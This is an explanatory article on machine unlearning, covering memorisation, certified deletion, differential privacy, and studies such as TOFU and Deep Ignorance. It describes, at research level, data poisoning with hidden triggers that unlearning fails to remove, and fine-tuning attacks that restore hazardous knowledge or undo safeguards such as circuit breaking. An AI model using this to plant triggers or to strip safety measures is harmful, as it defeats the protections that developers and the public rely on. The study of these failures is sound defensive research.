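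Most examples score much lower. Feldman proves that the average score over a training set is practically equal to the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. If a classifier correctly labels all of its training images and 95% of new ones, its average score is about 0.05. A model retrained without one randomly chosen image will therefore still label that image correctly about 95% of the time.

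An example can also affect what a model does with other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues use a second measure for this, which differs from the first only in what it tests:

cross-influence of i on j = P(a model trained on all the data gets j right) − P(a model trained on all the data except i gets j right)

A perfect deletion has three possible outcomes, two of which occur when the forget set has low cross-influence. If its memorisation scores are also low, the model doesn't change, as with the opening year. If the scores are high, the model loses only the deleted examples, as with the dog's name.

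If both are high, the model also loses knowledge that came from data nobody asked to delete. Suppose only the teacher's page explains that locals call the Ostley bridge Long Tom, and three other pages describe its repairs using only that name. When asked when workers last repainted the Ostley bridge, the original model answers correctly with probability 0.7. A model retrained without her page can't connect the repairs to the bridge, and the probability falls to 0.2. Her page had a cross-influence of 0.5 on that question, and a correct deletion has to remove that influence even though the repair pages are still in the retain set.

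Feldman's theory explains why such examples exist. Real datasets contain many rare kinds of case, some of which appear only once. A model that memorises its only photograph of an unusual bird may later recognise other birds of that species. The training algorithm can't distinguish these useful examples from mere oddities in advance, so it has to memorise both to be as accurate as possible.

Single documents seem to rarely have strong effects in language models. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the same kind of comparison to models trained on news articles. For a randomly chosen article outside the training set, the influence of every individual training article was close to zero. Training articles with low memorisation scores also had little influence on any article outside the training set.

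### How the year can survive

Now suppose the company wants to remove the year itself from the model. It deletes more and more pages and retrains from scratch each time. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Pages deleted | What still points to 1932 | Chance that the retrained model gives 1932 | Removed by the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 20 pages | 0.91 | – |
| The teacher's page | 19 other pages that state the year | 0.90 | 0.01 |
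| The 12 pages that a search finds | 8 pages that the search missed | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| All 20 pages | Hints on pages about other subjects | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| All 20 pages and the hints | The dates of similar bridges | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| All of these and the pages about similar bridges | Nothing | 0.01 | 0.90 |

After the teacher's request, the model can still give the year because other pages repeat it. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of such repetition on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their training data had 1,000 unique question-and-answer pairs and another 100 pairs that each appeared in five versions, the original and four copies with one token (a word or part of a word) of the answer replaced at random. They fine-tuned 1,000 models, each on a random half of this data, and compared the models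 that had trained on a given pair with those that hadn't.

Training on a unique pair lowered the model's loss on that pair by 1.41 on average. Training on one version of a pair with near-copies lowered it by only 0.495, because about 15 in 16 models that missed that version had trained on at least one of the other four. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-copies far better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one averaged 0.363, compared with 0.070 for unique pairs. A model can therefore recite a text with a low memorisation score, and deleting one copy of that text changes little. Paraphrases on real web pages differ by more than one token, so their effect may be weaker.

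In the next row of the table, the forget set is too small. A search for "Ostley bridge" finds 12 of the 20 pages and misses eight that misspell the town's name or write "the new crossing". The company can prove that it deleted the 12 pages exactly, but the model still usually gives the year. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish the forget set, S, from S-full, which contains every training example of what somebody wants removed. Retraining without S can produce a very different model from retraining without S-full, and the usual definition of unlearning refers only to S.

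Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer that removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman it can identify but leaves in photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes.

Finding all 20 pages matters more than their individual scores suggest. Each has a memorisation score of about 0.01, which adds up to 0.2, but deleting all 20 lowers the probability of the year by 0.56, from 0.91 to 0.35. Deleting any one page seems to make little difference while the other 19 remain. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing models trained on the whole forget set with models trained on none of it. Its score also uses logarithms, so it reflects how many times likelier the forget set made an answer, which for the year is 0.91 / 0.35, or 2.6 times.

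With all 20 pages gone, the model can still infer the year from hints in the remaining pages. Suppose one page mentions that the bridge and the town cinema opened in the same summer, and another gives the cinema's opening year as 1932. If the model has learned the first fact with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.8, and combines them half the time when a visitor asks about the bridge, it succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28. Otherwise, it can guess from similar bridges.

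The guess is better than chance because the county built all its road bridges between 1926 and 1935. A model that has learned this from other towns' pages can guess among those ten years and be right one time in ten. Adding 0.72 × 0.1 to 0.28 gives the 0.35 in the table. Once the company has deleted the hints, the model can only guess, and its accuracy falls to 0.1.

Generalisation of this kind can also reveal private information about people. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a certain phone number still learns what phone numbers look like and may produce that one. They also describe a model retrained without one person's records but with the records of many similar people. A user enters the person's address and some demographic details, and the model infers something about that person's health. If the inference is correct, the harm is much the same as if the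 model had kept the record.

To reach the last row, where the model has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of guessing correctly, the company must delete the cinema's opening date and the history of every other bridge in the county. Bogen and colleagues describe the same dilemma for Spiderman. Also removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might stop the model from drawing him, but it would destroy much that nobody wanted removed.

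### When the correct deletion is to do nothing

If the forget set made almost no difference, the original model is already close to the reference model. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested this with image classifiers. They calculated a memorisation score for every training image and built three forget sets of 3,000 images each, one with the lowest scores, one with the highest and one with scores near 0.5. They applied several uncertified unlearning methods and compared each resulting model's accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new images with that of a retrained model. A method whose accuracy matches the retrained model's exactly on all three gets a score of 1.

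On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, leaving the original model unchanged was among the best options for forgetting the least memorised images, but did very badly for the most memorised ones. Two methods that train the model to give random wrong labels showed the opposite pattern. For the least memorised images, they pushed accuracy on the forget set below that of the retrained model, which Zhao and colleagues call "overforgetting". The retrained model could recognise those images without having seen them, so a model that failed to recognise them was further from the retrained model than the original was.

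They then combined the best method for each group on a mixed forget set with 1,000 images from each. They did nothing for the least memorised images, continued training on the retain set for the middle group and used relabelling for the most memorised. This combination scored 0.965, while the best single method applied to all 3,000 images scored 0.849. On CIFAR-100, one active method was best for all three groups, so doing nothing isn't always best, even for the least memorised images.

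A low memorisation score is also weaker evidence than a certificate. The score concerns one event, whether the model gets the example right, whereas ε and δ limit how much the probability of any event can differ from its probability under retraining. The year on the teacher's page has a score of 0.01, but the same page taught the model the dog's name. A company that tested only the year would wrongly conclude that it did not need to change the model.

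Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. As Guo and colleagues showed, a company that trained its model this way has already met the guarantee for one deleted record and can leave the model as it is. In the guessing game, an observer can test whether a model trained on an example by checking whether the model gets it right. The observer's advantage over chance with this test is exactly the memorisation score, so the game's limits apply to the score too. When δ is tiny, the score can be at most 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1.

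The earlier limit of about 0.027 for the dog's name at ε = 1 applies here too, so the model hardly learned the name, leaving almost nothing for a deletion to remove. At the same ε, the model can give the year with probability 0.91, because it could have learned the year nearly as well from 19 other pages.

Models trained with differential privacy can still be accurate. According to figures that Feldman cites, such classifiers correctly identify 98% of handwritten digits and 82.7% of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without it. The loss of accuracy comes from not memorising rare cases. If someone asks the company to delete one photograph of a house number, the company can leave the model unchanged and still meet the guarantee, even though the model still identifies most house numbers correctly.

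Triantafillou and colleagues contrast this with a request to remove the whole subject, which would require a large change to the same model. The limit also weakens as the request grows. If ε = 1 for one page, then ε = 20 for all 20 pages, which rules out almost nothing.

### Data from a person and data about a person

Differential privacy has had this feature from the start. It protects people from the effects of taking part in a study but not from the study's conclusions, as the example of the smoker and his premiums showed. Dwork (2011) notes in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that these conclusions may also help the smoker, for instance by leading to a programme to stop smoking. A method that hid the conclusions from everyone would make the study pointless.

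This limit led to a dispute in 2016, when Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, described an attack on data from Gowalla, a service for sharing locations with friends. The attack combined differentially private answers with information about a user's friends to infer where the user had been. They concluded that differential privacy relies on a hidden assumption that people's records are independent of one another.

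Frank McSherry, one of Dwork's co-authors on a founding 2006 paper, replied in the comments that there is no such assumption. He said the guarantee is that nothing bad happens to you as a result of taking part, however closely the records are related. In his words, it conceals "the data *from* each individual", not the data about them. Mittal answered that withdrawing his own genome from a database might not keep it secret if a close relative's genome stayed in. McSherry agreed, but questioned whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution to protect their own secret.

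Mittal accepted the distinction but thought that related records are the norm in social, communication and genetic data, and that engineers who apply differential privacy without considering this will give users less protection than they expect. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal proposed adding more noise when records are more closely related. Their method requires an estimate of how strong the relationship is, and they acknowledge that a company could underestimate it.

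In a later dispute over the United States census, researchers predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, so the researchers doubted that the new system protected privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that the prediction describes a pattern in the population. If a voter moves to another neighbourhood, the prediction may change even though the voter's ethnicity has not.

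Certified unlearning takes on this position along with the comparison. The position suits the opening year, but it fits the law less well, because Article 17 of the GDPR covers personal data about someone, whoever wrote it. If a former pupil's page gives the teacher's home address, that address is her personal data, but a certificate for the deletion of her own page doesn't cover it. She would have to make a separate request, and the company would have to weigh it against the pupil's freedom of expression.

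### When a deletion has to remove a skill

Matching a retrained model can also mean losing more abilities than the company wants. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) discuss *derived capabilities*, abilities that a model gained from the forget set and can apply well beyond it. If the reference model lacks such an ability, a correctly unlearned model has to lack it too.

In the main example, a developer trains a model on step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems written by another company's language model, although that company's terms forbid this. The training makes the developer's model better at mathematics in general. The other company later demands that the developer remove the influence of these solutions.

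Suppose a model solves a certain type of hard problem with probability 0.7, and a model trained without the solutions would do so with probability 0.5. If the developer trained the first model to refuse every question in the forbidden dataset, a test using only those questions would report complete success, even though the model still solved new problems of the same type with probability 0.7. A certificate with ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ would require that probability to be between about 0.45 and 0.55. A probability of zero would also violate the certificate, because the model trained without the solutions still learned some mathematics from other sources.

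Yoon and colleagues therefore want to test the model on new problems that aren't in the forget set and compare the results to a reference model. When retraining is impractical, they accept a stated substitute as the reference, such as a copy of the model saved before it trained on the disputed data. They also recommend training the unlearned model a little further, to see whether it regains the skill faster than the reference model learns it.

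Data poisoning is a clear case of the same problem. An attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model makes a particular mistake whenever a certain trigger appears. Deletion has worked only if the trigger stops having an effect, whether or not the model can recite the planted examples. Yoon and colleagues cite tests on several kinds of attack and model in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the trigger's effect.

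Yoon and colleagues argue that a method which keeps a skill that came from the forget set may be useful, but shouldn't be called unlearning. They hold this view even if a developer objects that users want the mathematical skill and that nobody has a claim to arithmetic. They apply the same standard to invented answers. A model that has lost the dog's name may make one up, and if the reference model would do so equally often, the deletion is correct. A company that wants the model to say "I don't know" has to train that behaviour separately.

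Judging deletions one at a time is also risky when the data taught the model a skill. If the forbidden dataset contains 100,000 solutions, each probably added almost nothing, so the model trained on all of them is very close to one trained on 99,999. A developer who received 100,000 separate requests could justify leaving the model unchanged every time by looking only at the latest request. The model would then still have the whole skill, although none of the data that produced it remained in the retain set. The 20 bridge pages are a smaller example of this problem. To avoid it, the developer has to compare the model with one trained without everything deleted so far.

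## What have models trained without the targeted data been found to know?

The Ostley probabilities are only illustrations. Checking such numbers on a real model requires retraining it without the targeted data, which few people can afford. But researchers have sometimes trained a reference model, or something close to one, and tested what it could still do.

### An image model trained without unlicensed cartoons

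CommonCanvas is a family of text-to-image models trained on about 70 million Creative Commons-licensed images, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). That is less than 3% of the size of LAION, a large collection of web images, but the largest CommonCanvas model did about as well as the widely used Stable Diffusion 2 in human evaluations.

The training data of the image model CommonCanvas contain no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, so it can serve as the reference model for anyone who wants such pictures removed from an image model. When Bogen and colleagues prompted it with "Mickey Mouse", it drew a figure that a court could judge substantially similar to the character. They trace the resemblance to personal photographs in the training data, for example from Disney World, which their owners had licensed.

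Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, got recognisable pictures of SpongeBob, Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man from one version of the model. They write that its training data include no copyrighted imagery of these characters, but they also print training photographs that show the last three. The developers had selected images by licence, not by subject, so such photographs stayed in the data.

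These pictures show what the model can draw but not how often it does so. Alkhatib and colleagues used different settings for different pictures and didn't count failed attempts. Neither group compares CommonCanvas with a similar model trained on the unlicensed images as well, so the effect of leaving those images out is unknown. The captions may also have helped CommonCanvas produce these pictures. Most of the licensed photographs had no captions, so the developers used another model to write them. If that model recognised Mickey Mouse in a holiday snapshot and named him, information from its own training entered CommonCanvas's training data.

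A company accused of copying might still argue in court that the artist's work did not cause its model's output, because a model trained without that work draws the same figure. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because the remaining data may include other copies of the work or pictures derived from it. They are also wary of the opposite argument, that a changed output proves the work was the cause, because two training runs on the same data can produce different pictures.

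Filtering by subject is harder than filtering by licence. For *Opt-In Art* (2024), researchers tried to build a collection of photographs without any art in them. They removed images whose captions contained art-related keywords, then images that a matching program rated as close to art-related terms. In a check of 10,000 images, 315 contained artwork before filtering and 72 afterwards. At that rate, a collection of ten million photographs would still include about 72,000 containing artwork, such as a tapestry, logo or sculpture. The researchers also acknowledge that the language model reading the prompts may know about art from text.

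### Classifiers that lost a category

Alkhatib and colleagues retrained an image classifier on ImageNet without a set of images chosen to be forgotten, and its accuracy on those images fell from 84.06% to 33.07%. Random guessing among ImageNet's thousand categories would give 0.1%, so the retrained model could still label many images it had never seen.

In a second test, the classifier gave a list of possible labels for each image, with the length calibrated so that the list should contain the right label about 95% of the time. On the forget set, the retrained model's lists missed the right label 8% of the time, compared with 6% for the original model. Alkhatib and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining did not remove the unwanted ability. But the rates mean little without the lengths of the lists, because an unsure model can also include the right label by giving a longer list. A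 list of 950 of the 1,000 labels, picked at random, would include it 95% of the time.

Many experiments remove a whole category, such as every picture of a horse. The retrained classifier then scores 0% on horses, as expected, because no training example had that label. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, therefore tested the features that a network computes for each picture before choosing a label. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on these features to see whether they still distinguish the removed category.

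| Dataset | Categories removed | Probe accuracy on them, original model | Probe accuracy on them, retrained model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 94.02% | 77.35% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 94.00% | 67.33% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 of 100 | 75.00% | 85.20% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 100 | 75.90% | 60.94% | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 of 200 | 60.80% | 46.40% | 0.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 of 200 | 66.08% | 30.36% | 0.5% |

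The features a network learns from the other categories also distinguish most pictures of the missing one, though less well when more categories are missing. The probe needs labelled examples of the removed category, so its scores show that someone with a few labelled pictures could easily teach the retrained network the category, not that the network already has any concept of a horse.

Gao and colleagues use the probe mainly to argue that common uncertified methods leave the removed category in the features. The retrained models' scores weaken part of that argument. On CIFAR-10 with one category removed, two methods that relabel the forget set at random reached about 92.5%, well above the retrained model's 77.35%, which suggests leftover influence. But three other methods scored below the retrained model. On CIFAR-100 with one category removed, all seven methods scored below the retrained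 model, and lowering the probe's accuracy further would be overforgetting.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, retrained ten networks without one CIFAR-10 category, using different random seeds, and an eleventh as a check. They measured how similarly two networks arrange the pictures of the removed category, on a scale from 0 to 1. The eleventh network had an average similarity of 0.800 to the other ten, while the original network's was 0.580. Even networks retrained on identical data therefore differ noticeably in how they arrange pictures they were not trained on.

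One uncertified method looked successful by the usual tests, with 0% accuracy on the removed category and 97.87% on the rest, but the network it produced had a similarity of only 0.087 to the retrained networks. The best of the seven methods reached 0.630. The measure compares how networks arrange features, not what the networks can do, and Yong and colleagues don't treat a score within the normal range for retrained networks as proof of forgetting.

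### Questions about authors who don't exist

For large language models, researchers usually add a small amount of new knowledge by fine-tuning and count only that stage as training. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, then asked unlearning methods to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference model was fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

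A model that has never encountered these authors still scores above zero. Maini and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.3640 before the fine-tuning and 0.9849 after it. Partial credit is easy to get because the questions supply much of the wording. One correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gave the same sentence but guessed romance would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8. The reference model has also learned the style of the answers from the other authors, so it probably scores above 0.3640.

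Maini and colleagues compare an unlearned model with the reference model using a different measure, the truth ratio. For each question, this is the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct one, after adjusting for length. A model that remembers the author tends to have a low ratio. They then apply a statistical test to the two models' ratios across the whole forget set. Its p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. For a model trained on all the authors and one trained without 20 of them, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the test separates them easily.

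None of the four uncertified methods tested came close to the reference when removing two authors, since every p-value stayed below the usual threshold of 0.05. With larger forget sets, some methods reached high p-values, but only by ruining the model. One damaged model began answering a question about an author's career and then repeated the word "running".

Later that year, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a p-value of 0.99 after unlearning two authors, with almost no loss of general ability. That is much better, but two authors supply only 40 questions. With so few, the two distributions can differ by about 30 percentage points at some value of the ratio before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points. The test also uses only one number per question, so a high p-value doesn't establish small ε and δ for the whole model.

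Each fact about the fictitious authors in TOFU has a single source. Maini and colleagues designed the benchmark this way to imitate a private person who appears in one article. They point out that the benchmark supplies the forget set and so skips the problem of finding it.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that facts added by fine-tuning are also unusually easy to remove. The researchers applied the same unlearning method to two image-and-text models' knowledge of real faces and landmarks, learned in pretraining, and of invented ones, added by fine-tuning. The invented knowledge collapsed within one pass over the forget set, while the real knowledge faded much more slowly. A developer can always remove fine-tuned facts by going back to the model from before fine-tuning, but can't do this for pretrained knowledge. Good results on TOFU therefore reveal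 little about how well a method removes what a model learned from a web page in pretraining.

### Should the target be the retrained score or chance?

Benchmarks also set different target scores for a successful deletion. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) compares unlearning methods in eight settings. In some, the target is the score of a model retrained without the forget set. For WMDP, a four-option multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the target is 25%, the score expected from random guessing. For the opening year in Ostley, the first kind of target would be the reference model's 0.90, and the second would be about 0.1, a guess among ten likely years.

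The unlearning method PINT trains a model so that its internal state before each word of the forgotten text contains as little information as possible about that word. In one simplified example, the text gives an author's parents as a florist and a game developer. After unlearning, the model no longer predicts those occupations but still gets six of the nine words right. A model that had never read the text would also predict many of the common words. A method that made the model's state completely independent of the next word would therefore remove more than retraining does.

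Without a reference model, it can be impossible to tell whether a model's remaining knowledge comes from the targeted data or from other sources. Alkhatib and colleagues questioned a public version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the *Harry Potter* novels. When asked about the broomstick sport, it answered "Quaffle", the name of one of the balls, and placed the sport in Terry Pratchett's *Discworld*. The model may have learned the word from the novels or from encyclopedia articles about them, and only retraining without the novels could show which. MUSE, a benchmark for removing books and news articles, also uses real texts whose contents other sources may repeat. According to *OpenUnlearning* (2025), MUSE tests whether a model reproduces passages, answers questions about them and reveals that it trained on them.

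DUSK, a 2025 benchmark, builds in this overlap. Several of its documents state the same facts in different styles, and each also has facts of its own. After one document is deleted, a model should lose only the facts that appear in no other document, as happens with the dog's name and the opening year under retraining. In tests, many unlearning methods could remove the document's text but had trouble removing its unique facts without damaging the shared ones.

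Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of four popular benchmarks, whose forget and retain sets have little to do with each other. When they put a question about *Harry Potter* and a question about an unrelated fantasy series into the same prompt, unlearned models answered the unrelated question much worse than when it was asked alone. They did not test a retrained model, but one trained without *Harry Potter* would have no obvious reason to do worse on the question about the other series.

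### Retraining after finding only some of the bad data

Sometimes a developer discovers that part of the training data is wrong or that an attacker has tampered with it, but can identify only some of the affected examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) studied this problem in image classifiers. Retraining without the identified examples usually didn't repair the model unless the developer had identified most of the corrupted data. The corrupted examples left in the retain set were enough to teach the new model the same fault.

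In each case, retraining still deleted the identified examples perfectly, as it does with the 12 bridge pages that a search finds. Selective synaptic dampening, a method that weakens the parameters most important to the identified examples, had limited success when given only a small part of the corrupted data. That still brought it closer to the developer's real goal than the reference model. But a method that goes beyond the identified examples may also remove something harmless.

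When the unwanted signal appears only in the forget set, matching a retrained model is equivalent to removing the signal. One of the eight settings that Shkabrii and colleagues tested is close to this case. Its forget set contains random noise, and the test checks whether traces of the noise remain in the model. PINT was the only method that made the noise undetectable while keeping the model nearly as useful as before, but it needed the complete list of affected examples.

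### A language model that never read about a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a hazardous area of biology out of language models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained a baseline model on all the data and the others on filtered versions.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words. The strictest version removed all of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the last phase and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The team deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and many of the discarded documents were probably harmless. In the bridge example,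 this would be like deleting a good part of the county's history along with the 20 bridge pages.

The main test was the biology part of WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline model until it scored about 50%, twice the chance level. But they found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model could do almost as well without knowing any biology. They therefore used two stricter versions. One removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. In the other, which had 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

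When the options were hidden, the filtered models scored at chance. On the stricter multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the baseline model, as intended, but better than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a suppression method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text. The team saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

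They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the hazardous subject, whereas people had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is expected, since unrelated training can't bring back what a model never learned.

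A filtered model can still learn the subject from enough new text. The attack used 300 million tokens, which is a lot for an attacker but little compared with what the filter removed. If the discarded documents were of average length, the strict filter took about 42 billion tokens out of the main phase, roughly 140 times as many as the attack put back. The result therefore shows only that relearning the subject is slow at this scale.

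Some scores also rose for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents with deliberately false information about the subject, expecting to suppress the models' knowledge further, but scores on the hazardous questions often went up. They suspect the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them use shortcuts in the tests. An attack on the models' internal values also worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden. Small changes in these scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has gained or lost a fact.

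### When the missing information is in the prompt

The same team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage, because they could still understand text about a subject they had never learned.

Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this in 2024 and called it "ununlearning". They argued that a model with enough general ability can use removed knowledge as soon as a prompt supplies it, even after exact unlearning. Suppose the company has deleted every page and hint about the Ostley bridge. A visitor who pastes an old newspaper report into the prompt will still get the right year, and so will anyone whose assistant can search the web. A certificate doesn't prevent this, because the reference model would answer the same way. Shumailov and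 colleagues concluded that a developer who wants to keep certain content out of the answers must also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

How much this matters depends on how hard the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find a hazardous text, a person could usually find it without the model. They also suggest that companies that run a model on their own servers might benefit by keeping the hazardous knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can access.

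Circuit breaking made the models worse at using a passage about the hazardous subject, so combining it with filtering gave some protection against both fine-tuning and supplied passages. But none of the combinations held up when the team fine-tuned the models on the subject and also supplied the passage.

### Piecing a fact together from hints

A model may also infer a missing fact from hints scattered across its training data, as the Ostley model did with the cinema. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. Without seeing any of these documents again, the model could identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer further questions. Other models trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased.

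These were not reference models, because their pretraining data still included information about Paris. The models already knew where Paris is and what it is like, and only had to recognise which city fitted the distances. The hints were also numerous, consistent and all about one question, which scattered remarks on the web rarely are. Treutlein and colleagues found this kind of inference unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

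*Deep Ignorance* partly tests the same worry under more realistic conditions. Its filter removed whole documents that used the subject's vocabulary but kept general science. Any hints that remained were not enough for the filtered models to beat chance when the answer options were hidden. But those models were small even by 2025 standards, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make them competitive with the best models of their size. The same filter could fail on a much larger model, which might reconstruct more from the remaining documents.

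## What does a certificate prove to someone who needs the knowledge gone?

The filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues were never trained on text about the hazardous subject, and they also scored at chance on it when the answer options were hidden. A company that deletes data would like to claim both that its model is as if it had never trained on the data and that the model no longer contains the information in it, but either claim can be true without the other.

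The table gives an example of each combination, using the invented probabilities for the Ostley bridge. In every row, the teacher has asked the company to delete her page. Each number is the probability that the model answers correctly.

| What the company does | What a visitor asks for | As if never trained on her page? | Does the model know the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes her page exactly | The dog's name | Yes | No (0.01) |
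| Deletes her page exactly | The opening year | Yes | Yes (0.90) |
| Damages the parameters until the model can only guess | The opening year | No | No (0.10) |
| Leaves the model unchanged | The dog's name | No | Yes (0.80) |

The damaged model would suit someone who wanted the year gone, but it violates a strict certificate. The reference model gives the year nine times as often, and allowing that gap would require an ε of at least about 2.2. Training the model to refuse every question about the bridge is worse by this measure, because the model then gives the year with probability zero. The second inequality becomes 0.90 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which holds only if δ is at least 0.90, whatever the value of ε.

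The company can avoid this conflict by deleting the page first and adding the refusals afterwards as post-processing, which leaves the certificate intact.

A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. Fine-tuning has restored much of what suppressed models seemed to have lost, so a company that only trains its model to refuse may have removed neither the data's influence nor the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter must be able to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him, so the whole system still contains the information even if the model doesn't. Similarly, a filter that blocks the answer "1932" has to contain the year.

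### One word for two goals

Researchers use "unlearning" for both goals. Two papers from 2026 try to clear up the confusion, but they assign the word in opposite ways.

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish training, which fits a model to a fixed set of examples, from learning, which means the model also does well on new examples of the same kind. They therefore use "untraining" for reversing the effect of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour or concept that the examples represent. The reference for untraining is a model trained on the retain set, while the reference for unlearning is a model trained without any example of the behaviour. In these terms, the certificates described so far are certificates of untraining.

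Removing the forget set's influence also removes a behaviour when the set contains every example of that behaviour. If the company deletes only the teacher's page, it removes that page's influence, but the model still knows the year from the other 19 pages. If it deletes all 20 pages that state the year, it also removes the model's knowledge of the year.

In practice, a company often can't list every example of the knowledge it wants removed. A search may miss some, as the search for the Ostley pages missed eight. The same examples can also represent different pieces of knowledge. The 12 pages that the search found could represent the opening year, everything about the Ostley bridge, or all the county's road bridges, and each of these has a different full set of examples. Researchers who work with someone else's pretrained language model often can't see its training data, so their forget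 set may never have been part of it. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude some general abilities from their definition, such as detecting edges in pictures, because so many different images can teach these abilities that there may be no natural set to remove.

Even if the list were complete, a model retrained without all 20 pages could still infer the year from hints such as the page about the cinema. Whether that page belongs on the list depends on what someone decides to count as an example.

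If a membership inference test doesn't detect that the 12 deleted pages were in the training data, that is some evidence of successful untraining. But the model may still output the year because it was trained on the other eight pages, and the same test might detect those. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore consider membership tests on the forget set unsuitable when the goal is to remove a dangerous behaviour.

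Yoon and colleagues want to use "machine unlearning" only for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and to give the remaining goals other names, such as suppression, editing and alignment. They argue that a list of data to delete, together with the training algorithm, determines the reference model, whereas a request to forget a subject requires somebody to set a policy. Forgetting Stephen King could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of their adaptations. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody must decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

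Yoon and colleagues answer several objections to using a retrained model as the standard for unlearning. One is that nobody can afford to retrain a very large model for comparison, so a workable definition should refer to what the model reveals. They reply that the cost of checking a claim doesn't change its meaning, and that a developer can name a substitute reference or claim only that the model doesn't disclose the information. Another is that a retrained model is a poor target because it may invent answers or repeat deleted information that it learned from other sources. They agree that both can happen but say neither means the deletion has failed.

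Other researchers would keep "unlearning" as a broad term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this as a compromise if each qualifier comes with its own guarantee and reference. Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied with a similar pair already in use, "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because they find it unclear whether the terms describe the method or the result. A method given a single page could change nothing, remove only that page's influence or remove a whole concept.

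The same disagreement came up in July 2025, when academic experts met data protection regulators at an event run by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) describes a strict definition of unlearning that covers retraining and changes to the parameters, and a broader one that also includes filters. The experts agreed that people should at least make clear which method they mean.

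Bogen and colleagues use "unlearning" loosely and focus on the distinction between removing data's influence from a model and suppressing outputs. They doubt that retraining deserves the name "gold standard", because it can only act on examples that someone can identify in the dataset, not on a pattern that the model has inferred from many examples together. They say "structural removal" instead of "exact unlearning", which readers could take to mean that a model has perfectly forgotten something.

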